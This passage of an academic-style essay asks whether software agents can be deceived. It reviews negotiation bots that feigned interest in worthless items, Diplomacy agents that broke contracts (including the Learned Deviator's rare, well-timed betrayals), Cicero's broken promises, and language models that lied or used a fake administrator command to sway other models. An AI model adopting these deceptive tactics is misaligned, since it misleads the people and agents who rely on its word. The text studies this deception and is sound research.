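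The argument from what an entry does fails for entries that have no effect. If no plan responds to a new entry, an AgentSpeak agent discards the event triggered by the addition but keeps the entry. Unless something else in the program reads it, a false entry can remain for years without affecting anything. A seller that planted such an entry would have put a falsehood in the target's memory, but would not have deceived the target unless a programmer later added a plan that used the entry.

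Ivan comes close to this. The false entry about safety leads Ivan to the false conclusion that it should buy the BMW. The example ends there, and Sarkadi and colleagues don't model a plan for paying. If Ivan had a plan that paid for any car marked "buy", it would lose its money because of Donald's answer, and would have kept it if it had learned the truth first. A correction that arrived after Donald's answer but before the payment might not prevent the payment. Vieira and colleagues leave belief revision to other parts of the agent, so "not safe" would replace "safe" only if the programmer had arranged for it.

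## Negotiation bots that feigned interest

Facebook researchers trained neural networks to haggle in plain English and reported in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) that the networks had learned to deceive. The bots sometimes asked for objects that were worthless to them and later gave those objects up as if making a concession. It is hard to judge whether this was deception, because neural networks contain no list of beliefs that anyone can read.

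### How the bots learned to bargain

In the game, two players see the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls, and must agree on who gets what. Each player's values for the objects are private and total 10 for the whole pile. Every kind of object is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. If they fail to agree, both score 0.

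Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played the game with one another and produced 5,808 dialogues. Lewis and colleagues used most of these to train a network to imitate people. The network reads one word at a time and updates a list of 128 numbers after each word, which it uses to predict the next one. When the conversation ends, another part of the network predicts the agreed division. The trained network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

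Lewis and colleagues then trained the imitator with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. One copy of the imitator bargained with another in 4,086 simulated conversations, with the first copy's score as the reward. They kept the second copy fixed because the bots drifted away from human language when both were learning.

The researchers also gave some bots a way to plan. Before each message, a planning bot drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the draft with the best expected score. Lewis and colleagues point out that a bot that only imitates people is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, because the human players were generally honest. A planning bot may still send a deceptive message if that draft has the best expected score.

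They tested each kind of bot against the original imitator and against people. These are the average scores, with failed negotiations counted as 0:

| Bot | Bot vs imitator | Bot vs person | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% |

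The bot with both improvements scored almost twice as much as the imitator. It only narrowly beat people, who often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent.

### The worthless books

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no count. In the example they print, a person and the bot with both improvements negotiate over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing to it. For the person, each book was worth 1, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

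The bot began with "You can have the ball if i can have everything else", asking for four books that were worth nothing to it. The person refused because "the ball is not going to give me anything". The bot then wrote "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the person accepted. The bot scored 10 and the person 6.

The person's objection was false, since the ball was worth 2 to them. The bot never claimed that the books were worth anything to it, so it made no false statement. Its request could still be deceptive, because asking for something usually suggests that one wants it.

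A simpler explanation is that the bot was asking for as much as it could. Taking the books would not have lowered its score, so it had no reason to leave them out of its first offer. To show that the bots feigned interest as a tactic, one would have to check whether they asked for worthless objects more often than the imitator did, and whether they got better deals when they did so. The average scores can't be used to check this because they combine the effect of feigned interest with that of every other tactic the bots learned.

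### What the partner had to go on

The printed example shows a bot negotiating with a human, so it provides little evidence about whether software can be deceived. The bots' training partner, a fixed model that imitated human negotiators, is more relevant.

The imitator received the conversation so far and six numbers, which gave the quantity of each kind of object and its own value for it. It never received the other player's values, either as input or as training labels. However, it learned to predict the other player's words as well as its own, and those words depend partly on the other player's values. Someone who needs the hats, for example, will tend to reject offers without them. An estimate of those values would have improved the imitator's predictions, and training may have produced one somewhere in the 128 numbers. But the imitator might have predicted well enough from simpler patterns,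 such as that a player who has asked for the hats twice will probably ask again.

So the first of the four questions, whether the target has a state that represents the relevant fact, remains open. If the imitator has an estimate of how much the bot values the books, the second question is easy to answer, because an estimate of 2 is false when the true value is 0.

The third question is whether the bot's request caused the error. The imitator might expect the books to be worth something to the other player before any messages are exchanged. If the books are worth 0 to the imitator, the rules guarantee that they are worth something to the other player. The request would have misled the imitator only if it raised the imitator's estimate above its initial level or stopped the imitator from correcting it.

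On the fourth question, a player in the imitator's position would benefit from knowing the truth. If the person in the printed example had known that the bot cared only about hats, they could have held out for one hat, the books and the ball. That would have given them 8 points instead of 6 and left the bot with 5. A partner that uses an estimate of the other side's values should bargain harder once it learns that the books are worth nothing to the other side.

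The imitator is a better candidate for belief than the robots that followed blue lights. Its own values are a separate input, so an experimenter can change what it is bargaining for while keeping the other player's messages the same. Thormann's definition of a g-belief requires this, among other things. But the imitator was trained to copy people who wanted points and was never rewarded for getting points itself.

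### Learned deception or an exploited habit

Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a skill that requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, and say that their bots learned it just by pursuing their goals. Ward and colleagues say the bots learned to deceive from self-play, although only one of the two players was learning. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, also say the bots learned to deceive, and define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth.

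This definition deliberately leaves open whether the deceiver has beliefs, but the victim must have them. Park and colleagues mostly have human victims in mind. They also argue, much as Dennett does, that some AI systems may well have beliefs, because attributing beliefs to those systems helps to predict what they say. By that standard, the imitator would count as having beliefs only if "it thinks the bot wants the books" predicted its replies better than a list of its verbal habits did.

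In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff discusses AI agents in general and argues that an agent can learn deceptive behaviour without understanding what deception is. She is more cautious about saying that an AI can be deceived. When she describes attacks that "deceive" an AI into believing something incorrect, she corrects "believing" to "classifying".

A sceptic can explain the bots' success without supposing that the imitator believed anything. The imitator had fixed habits of reply, and reinforcement learning found messages that triggered the replies that benefited the bots. Two of the bots' other tactics support this explanation. The bots often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitator than on people. They also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots learned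 this from the human dialogues, where such openings usually came near the end and the other player rarely went on bargaining. If the imitator gave in because of those words, it behaved much like the phrase-matching purchasing program.

That doesn't prove that feigned interest worked the same way, because a network can have crude verbal habits and also keep a rough estimate of what its partner wants.

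*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes deception learned by trial and error from deception that targets another agent's inferences. It puts the Go program AlphaGo in the first group because AlphaGo simulates its opponent's moves without an explicit model of the opponent. The 2017 bots planned in a similar way, by simulating what their partner might write. They could therefore have found a misleading message without representing what the partner believed, but this doesn't show whether the partner had beliefs.

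Chávez Heras, who works on digital culture at King's College London, objects to Park and colleagues on different grounds. He argues that systems built to win games where deceit helps are doing what they should, and that the people who set their goals share responsibility. He may be right about who is to blame, but whether a software opponent was deceived is a separate question.

### Two tests that could decide

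Researchers could test whether the imitator holds an estimate of how much the other player values the books. Using dialogues in which both players bargained honestly, they would fit a simple formula, known as a probe, that calculates this value from the imitator's 128 numbers. They would then apply the probe to dialogues in which a bot asked for books that were worthless to it. If the probe's estimate rose after the request, the bot's message would have made the imitator's state less accurate.

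The probe might only be detecting that someone had mentioned books, so the researchers would need to check that it gives a low reading after "you can keep the books". The imitator might also carry the information without using it. To test this, the researchers would need to change the 128 numbers until the probe read 0 and see whether the imitator then bargained harder.

The other test, which follows the counterfactual definition of belief, is to rerun the negotiation after telling the partner the bot's true values. The imitator has no input for those values, but one could tell it in words without retraining it, since the human players sometimes mentioned what an object was worth to them. If the bot wrote that the books were worth nothing to it, an imitator with a usable belief about the bot's values should stop treating them as a concession. If the imitator's behavior didn't change, it might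 have no such belief or might have failed to understand the sentence, and the probe could help distinguish these explanations.

Lewis and colleagues ran neither test, since they were studying how to train good negotiators. They made their code and dialogues public, so others could still run the tests.

### Bargaining between language models

Newer studies try to measure what a negotiator believes about the other side. Profit alone is a poor guide to those beliefs. *PieArena* (2026) analyses 3,270 negotiations between language models. On average, a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3.2 percentage points more of the gains. The association is small and doesn't show that the opponent believed the lies.

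Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, returned to the 2017 game with three books, two hats and a ball. They score deception by how much less accurate the listener's beliefs become:

(error after the conversation − error before it) / number of messages from the speaker

Suppose the speaker sends four messages, and the listener's credence that the books matter to the speaker rises from 0.5 to 0.9, when they are worthless to the speaker. The error has grown by 0.4, and dividing that by four messages gives a score of 0.1 before rescaling. Subtracting the initial error keeps the score from including any error the listener had from the start.

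Abdulhai and colleagues use a separate language model to estimate the listener's beliefs from the dialogue and the listener's private information. The resulting scores agreed with human ratings of deceptiveness better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79. But the human raters also judged the dialogues from outside, so their agreement does not show that the listener held those beliefs. A listener that picked its replies by matching phrases would get the same score as one that believed every word, if their replies read the same.

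Li, Chen and colleagues asked about beliefs more directly in *Mind or Message?* (2026). Pairs of language models negotiated 160 times over five issues, and each model had a private table of how much each issue was worth to it. They then had a model read each transcript from a negotiator's position, with that negotiator's table, and name the partner's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

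The model seems to have based many of its answers on its own values. In another version, it read the transcript as an outsider with its own stake in such deals. It named the partner's priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its values matched the partner's, but only 51.6% when the researchers inverted its values and left the transcript unchanged. This matters for the third question, since a negotiator may wrongly think its partner wants the books only because it wants them itself. To attribute the error to the partner's message, researchers would have to show that the error was smaller without the message.

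The answers are also only indirect evidence of what the negotiators believed. The negotiators came from two model families, but a single model answered all the questions, so many answers came from a different model than the one that had bargained. Li and colleagues add that what a model reports may differ from what guided its moves.

The fourth question is whether a model uses what it knows about its partner. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), some negotiators received a list of the partner's preferences at the start, which is close to the rerun that nobody tried with the 2017 bots. Their beliefs about the partner were fairly accurate by the middle of the negotiation, but they made little use of them to propose trades that would suit both sides. They mostly made small adjustments to the current offer. If a negotiator would make the same offers whatever it thought its partner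 wanted, a false belief about the partner would not have made its outcome any worse.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small language model writes down its current belief about its partner at each decision, along with its move and the reaction it expects. Training the model to make better inferences about its partner also made it a better negotiator. This connects inference with bargaining in general, but it doesn't show that any particular belief led to a particular move. Because the belief is written as text, an experimenter could test this by changing "wants the books" to "has no use for the books" just before the model chooses, and seeing whether it still gives up a hat to get them.

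## Diplomacy agents that relied on broken promises

The 2017 bots feigned interest, but nobody has shown that their partner had any expectations about them. Expectations are easier to find in some programs that play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can make and break agreements. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplomacy agents that use a fixed rule to change their forecast of a partner's next move as soon as the partner accepts a deal.

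In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for provinces called supply centres. Whoever controls more than half of these wins. Each turn starts with private talks, and then everyone's moves take effect at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, so players benefit greatly from allies. But players don't have to keep their promises, and one who trusts a neighbour and leaves a border unguarded may lose territory there.

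### Agreements as limits on moves

The agents use two neural networks from earlier work on a version of the game in which players don't talk. One gives the probability of each move a player might make, and the other estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Kramár and colleagues kept both networks fixed and added a way for the agents to negotiate.

The agents exchange contracts instead of messages in English. A contract lists the moves that each of two players may make next turn. Under a peace contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies or a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. Another kind fixes the exact move of every unit on both sides.

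Before offering peace, an agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and makes the offer if the contract improves its estimated chance of winning. For exact-move contracts, it looks for the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each could expect without it, which favours balanced offers. Each agent can choose only one exact-move contract per turn, so an agent that received a one-sided offer would probably choose another agent's offer instead.

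Once two agents have signed, an honest one (a "Baseline Negotiator") rules out every move that the contract forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

π′(*a*) = π(*a*) / Σ π(*b*) if the contract allows move *a*, and 0 otherwise

The sum is over all moves *b* that the contract allows. The agent does this for both its own moves and its partner's. It then tests its possible moves against moves sampled from these forecasts and plays the one with the best average result.

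Suppose, with invented numbers, that Green thinks Red will attack with probability 0.5, stay put with probability 0.3 and move elsewhere with probability 0.2. After they sign a peace contract, Green's estimates become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If Green guards the border, it has a 20% chance of winning the game. Sending the guard to fight a third player gives it a 30% chance if Red doesn't attack but only 5% if Red does. Without the contract, Green calculates its chance of winning if it sends the guard away as 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, so it keeps the guard at home. With the contract, it calculates that chance as 30%, so it sends the guard away.

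Negotiators with binding exact-move contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate, and those with binding peace contracts won up to 56% more often.

### Agents that break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break contracts. A "Simple Deviator" signs contracts like an honest agent but chooses its moves as if it had signed nothing. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it if a forbidden move would give it a better chance of winning than any permitted move.

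Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators, which went on signing contracts with agents that had already betrayed them.

The researchers tried two defences. A "Binary Negotiator" makes no more contracts with a partner that has broken one with it. A "Sanctioning Agent" also retaliates by maximising its own chance of winning minus the deviator's, rather than its own chance alone, so it will accept some loss to hurt the deviator. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

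The "Learned Deviator" can still gain a small advantage by keeping its contracts until breaking one would help it a lot and its partners could do little to retaliate. The researchers tuned it against six Sanctioning Agents. With peace contracts, the best version kept 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. In the few games where it broke a contract, it won 53.1% of the time. Those games lasted about 101 turns, and it first broke a contract at turn 82 on average.

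The sanctions work by making betrayal less rewarding. They don't help an agent predict betrayal, because a Sanctioning Agent trusts each new partner as completely as a Baseline Negotiator does until that partner breaks a contract with it.

### What the betrayed agent gets wrong

Suppose Red signs the peace contract and attacks anyway. Green's forecast of Red's next move was a state that represented a fact outside Green. It was more clearly false than the purchasing program's credence of 0.8, because it assigned the attack zero probability.

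Red's signal caused the error, since Green would have put the chance of an attack at 0.5 if Red hadn't signed. The error also guided Green's move. If someone replaced Green's forecast with Red's real move, Green would compare 20% with 5% and keep its guard at home. This test wouldn't require retraining Green, because its planning procedure already takes a forecast of the other players' moves as an input.

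With exact-move contracts, correcting a Baseline Negotiator's expectation could change its behaviour only before it signs. The expectation affects which contract it chooses, because it chooses by simulating both sides' promised moves. Once it has signed, it plays the move it promised, even if it then learns the truth.

A sceptic could say that the agents believe nothing and that their designers made a simplifying assumption. But when people accept an assumption without believing it, they have another estimate, which shows up in what they say or bet. Green has no such estimate, because nothing in the program represents a chance that Red will sign a contract and then cheat. Green still has the figure of 0.5, but uses it only to forecast what Red would do without a contract.

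A better objection is that Green learns nothing from experience. After ten betrayals, it still assigns an eleventh zero probability, which makes it look like the phrase-matching program. But that program goes straight from the words to the purchase, while Green uses the contract to make a forecast, which can lead to different moves on different boards. Green has a belief, but almost no evidence affects it. A Binary Negotiator does slightly better, because after one betrayal it signs no more contracts with Red, so its forecast of an attack returns to 0.5.

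The deviators can make the same mistake as Green. If two Conditional Deviators sign a peace contract, each plans on the assumption that the other will keep it, and both are wrong if both then attack.

### Dropped promises and insincere ones

Green forecasts what Red will do, not what Red intends. A listener normally infers both from a promise, but may be right about only one. If someone makes a promise in good faith and later changes their mind, the listener was right about the intention but wrong about the action.

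The Conditional Deviator is surprisingly close to this case. It negotiates with the same code as an honest agent, and when it evaluates a contract, it simulates both sides keeping it, including itself. Only when it chooses its move does it consider what the contract forbids. At the moment of signing, then, the program contains no plan to break the contract, so it is hard to show that it counts as a deceiver under either the traditional definition or Carson's. (Its programmers knew what it would do, so a company that used such an agent in business could still be acting dishonestly.)

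A small change to the code would make the agent insincere. Suppose it evaluated each contract by simulating itself as free to attack and its partner as bound to peace. It would then sign some contracts only because they would stop its partner from attacking or guarding against it. The agent would have no reason to sign these contracts if its partner were going to behave that way anyway, so it would pass the test for intention that Ward and colleagues use.

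Green's forecast would be the same in both cases. Green's program is enough to show that Green was wrong about Red's move, but not whether Red deceived it. The functional definition would count both cases as deception, because in both the signal benefits Red and leads Green to do what would have been sensible if Red had kept the peace.

A player who makes an honest promise but later decides to attack can still deceive by sending a reassuring message after that decision. The agents built by Kramár and colleagues can't do this because they send nothing between signing a contract and moving, but programs that negotiate in English can.

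### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play Diplomacy in English at a human level. In 2022, it played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who hadn't been told they were facing an AI. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%.

A planning module chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to, and a language model wrote a message to fit those moves. A filter removed messages that contradicted the plan, although in a test it caught only 65% of them. Cicero revised its plan each time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that this design had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

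Park and colleagues' survey of AI deception began as a critique of that claim. In one of its examples, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats, Cicero promised to support England while secretly arranging an attack with Germany. Chávez Heras asks which was more deceptive, the program or the company that tried to persuade people the program wouldn't lie to win.

Both sides could be right about what they describe, because Cicero's design only loosely connects its messages to its plans. Cicero can tell England the truth about its plan, change the plan after hearing from Germany, and never mention the change. The planning module also chooses moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model works from moves generated by a second model that imitates human players, so a promise about next year doesn't express any plan that Cicero has. A separate filter blocks messages that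 would hurt Cicero's position, such as one revealing an attack to its victim, so Cicero can stay silent when telling the truth would put it at a disadvantage.

In the example of England and Germany, whether Cicero's promise was insincere depends on whether its plan already included the attack when it wrote to England. If Cicero added the attack later, it broke a promise that had matched its plan at the time.

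Diplomacy players have strategic reasons to be mostly honest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports the observations of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. It explains that lies have to be rare to be effective because each one makes the other player less trusting. The Learned Deviator ended up with a similar policy when the researchers tuned it against opponents that punish betrayal.

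### How often Cicero broke its word

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The players knew that some opponents were programs, and they marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral. A program also extracted the moves each message committed its sender to and checked them against the sender's final orders.

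| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke its word less often than people did, although people suspected it of lying about twice as often as they suspected one another. The rates of broken promises are rough estimates from a program that flags messages. In a check against expert judgement, only about half of the messages it flagged were real cases, and it missed more than a quarter of the cases the experts found. The program also can't detect a player who falsely agrees to an alliance without naming a move.

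A player can break a commitment without having lied. In one game, France agreed to keep the province of Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Experts reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent and judged 16 to be lies. The senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies, along with 72 others that the experts thought were honest. Some of these disagreements presumably involve promises that players meant at the time and later dropped.

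Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as deception when a player changes plans without saying so, because the listener may act on the old plan. Under the traditional definition, whether this is deception would depend on whether the player stayed silent in order to mislead.

### Cicero as a target

The league games can't show one program deceiving another, since Cicero's opponents there were people. But Cicero itself could be a victim, because it predicts what each player will do and uses these predictions to choose its moves. It assumes that each player picks a policy π that maximises

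*u*(π) − λ*D*(π, τ)

Here *u* is how well the policy serves that player's interests, and τ is what people usually do in that position after that conversation. *D* measures how far π departs from τ, and λ determines how much that departure counts. A promise affects the prediction by changing τ, but if breaking the promise would benefit the player greatly, *u* shifts the prediction toward the player breaking it.

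Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, suggests a truce to England. If England agrees to retreat, Cicero puts the chance of a retreat at 85%, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England replies with hostility, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and stays to defend. If England agrees but asks Cicero to give up two important positions, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

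If England agreed to the truce and then attacked, all four questions would have fairly clear answers. Cicero would have a credence that England would keep the truce, it would be badly inaccurate, England's message would have raised it, and Cicero would have weakened its defences because of it. Cicero is harder to fool than Green because it weighs a promise against the other player's interests. It estimates what the sender will do, but never whether a message is a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses estimates of how good a position is to detect deceptive offers in Diplomacy, and reports that the method's warnings are usually right but that it misses many lies.

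In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2% of their messages to other people (45 messages). The researchers didn't measure how Cicero's predictions changed after these lies. They note that measuring deception would require comparing the listener's beliefs before and after it, and leave this for future work. This should be feasible with Cicero, because it computes its predictions as numbers that a researcher could record.

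When one copy of Cicero suggested a move that another copy hadn't been planning, the second copy made that move 7% of the time. This is some evidence of how much the copies rely on one another's messages, but some of the changes may have had other causes, since Cicero also revises its plans after receiving messages from other players.

In a separate experiment, seven copies of Cicero played 180 games in which only three of them could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, but they gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres more than random ones, and the difference could easily be chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centres. Perhaps the copies made little use of the messages, or perhaps the gains and losses from trusting them cancelled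 out. In either case, a broken promise between two copies of Cicero may do much less damage than one between the agents built by Kramár and colleagues.

### Language models that play each other

Cicero needed special training, but ordinary language models can now play the whole game from written instructions. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models from that year play France, while a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers. They tracked France's promises for four of the models, over eight games each. One judge model picked out the promises, and another decided whether France's next orders had kept them.

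| Model playing France | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues' figures are the share of each kind of promise that the model broke. They are far higher than Cicero's rates, but Cicero's rates are shares of all messages, including messages that contained no promise.

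Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom most. Mistakes in writing orders could explain part of this pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but supporting another unit requires a correctly written order. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the second judge counted failing to act as breaking a promise. A failed attempt to help could therefore be counted as a broken promise.

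The models' private diaries could help separate these cases. After each round of talks, a model writes down the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. If it writes that it won't, and wrote the same before promising, the promise was insincere. If it writes that it will and then does something else, it changed its mind or made a mistake. The judges saw only messages and orders, so the published rates combine all these cases.

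In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back its armies and offered talks about a demilitarised zone in the Alps in return. Italy complied, and France invaded about a year and a half later in game time. The diary entry that Duffy and colleagues quote is France's plan for the invasion, so it doesn't show whether France already intended to invade when it made the offer. Italy's compliance also doesn't prove that it believed the offer, because the same message threatened war if it refused.

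The best evidence about what a betrayed model expected is how it rated the other players. After each round of talks, each model labels every other player an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. Llama 4 Maverick gave the other player a friendlier label than it got in return about 40% of the time, and GPT-4o gave a less friendly one more than 40% of the time. A model that labels its future attacker an ally may have a false belief about it. The label could also describe the model's own attitude, since a player can call another an ally and still expect it to betray them next turn.

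Duffy and colleagues also tested whether lies could change these labels. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, had Mistral Small play those powers, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a given method. An attempt succeeded if a power stopped calling Turkey an enemy. They report a success rate of 11% for lying, which was higher than for appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, and 31% for a fake administrator's command. The command may have worked as an order rather than as a deception.

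Each trial ended after one round of talks, so it isn't clear whether a power that had stopped calling Turkey an enemy would also have stopped guarding against it. This would be easy to check, because the researchers' software can replay a turn many times from the same position. Before the powers wrote their orders, researchers could ask each one how likely Turkey was to attack, then show some of them Turkey's real orders and see which moved their armies back to the border.

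## Whether language models have beliefs that guide what they do

Asking a Diplomacy model how likely Turkey is to attack helps predict its defences only if its answer and its orders depend on the same estimate. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for such an estimate in nine language models. For each case, they inferred one hidden number from some of a model's answers, then checked whether it predicted the rest. If it did, they interpreted the number as the model's degree of belief.

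### Sixteen questions about one fact

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the medical domain, a model read a short profile of a patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the scientific domain, it read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged whether the first would produce the higher average result.

The remaining cases came from games of Werewolf between language models. A few players are secretly werewolves who eliminate the others at night, and by day everyone votes on whom to throw out. The model read what one innocent player had seen so far and judged whether a certain other player was a werewolf. This domain is the closest to deception between programs, because werewolves survive by misleading the other players.

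Smolin and Wilder asked sixteen separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was: one wanted a probability, one a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to decide as it saw fit. The other twelve gave it a rule in one of three forms, for example:

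- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

The best choice is the same under these three rules. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet wins 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero when *p* is above 0.2. A model that acts on a single estimate should therefore switch from no to yes at the same point under all three.

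### From answers to a degree of belief

The hidden number, *z*, ranges from 0, when the model is sure the fact is false, to 1, when it is sure the fact is true. Finding a number that fits the answers would prove little, because a complicated enough rule could turn one number into any pattern of behaviour. Wilder adds in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour makes sense if we assume strange enough beliefs and preferences. The test therefore needs a standard for how a belief should affect choices.

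The standard that Smolin and Wilder use is monotonicity. As *z* rises, the model must become more likely to screen the patient, vote against the player or take the bet. It can't become more willing up to 0.6 and then less willing again. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted the formula

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β above 0

Here *P* is the chance that the model says yes. The slope β determines how sharply the model switches from no to yes, and α and β together determine where it switches. Suppose that a model switches at 0.2. With invented slopes, its chances of saying yes would be:

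| Degree of belief *z* | Steep slope (β = 3) | Shallow slope (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 62% |

Both models satisfy monotonicity, but knowing *z* helps much more in predicting the one with the steep slope.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on others. In each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. Neither giving each case two hidden numbers nor replacing the formula with a more flexible curve noticeably improved the predictions.

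### How well one number predicts the rest

The main score is concordance. It is the share of pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, counting only pairs of cases in which a model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The strong models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weak models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability.

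In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the formula to predict kinds of decisions it had never been fitted to. For example, they fitted it to thresholds and costs and then predicted bets, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the third. The predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones.

For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured as improvement over guessing. Asking a misled agent one question may therefore be nearly as informative as asking sixteen, although a weak model's stated probability is less informative.

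Weaker models also switched at different points depending on how the question was worded. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack beliefs, since the models' answers to the different questions still rose and fell together. A model may have a rough estimate and be bad at turning it into a number or a bet, as many people are. Wording had little effect on the strongest models.

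### What agreement between answers leaves open

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Suppose, for example, that the phrase-matching program had sixteen rules instead of one, and each depended on how many urgent words the seller's message contained. The word count would predict all sixteen answers perfectly, but it would be a fact about the message, not an estimate of the stock.

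That explanation fits the strongest models less well. They switched close to whatever threshold was given in the question, in three unrelated domains, so their hidden number behaves like a probability and not just a count of cues. Their decisions also contained little information about the truth beyond *z*. If two patients had the same *z*, knowing that the model chose to screen only one of them was little help in telling which was ill.

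The sixteen questions also included an instruction to reason before answering, so the model worked through the case afresh each time. Its answers could agree because it reasons similarly each time, even if it stored no estimate in between. This matters if a belief is a stored sentence, but less on Dennett's view, where the only test is whether ascribing the belief predicts what the system does.

The largest gap in the evidence on deception is that nobody added a false message to see whether *z* changed. Researchers could use the Werewolf transcripts to test this by inferring *z* from the full transcript, then again with a werewolf's false accusation removed. The difference would show how far the accusation shifted the model's estimate.

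### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of whether a language model has a mind into one about its dispositions to act and one about its internal representations. Smolin and Wilder studied only the dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for starting with the representations. Economists can find out what a person believes by paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and change every number inside the network, which they can't do with a brain.

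Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark that the network puts on a claim to record whether it is true, and then uses in choosing its words. They propose four conditions, which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the mark is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the mark respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the claim.
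- Uniformity: the same kind of mark works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the mark affects what the model writes, in the way that a belief should.

Requiring accuracy makes sense even when studying false beliefs, because a mark can't be wrong about anything unless it has some connection to the truth. A mark that usually follows the truth can still be wrong about a particular warehouse.

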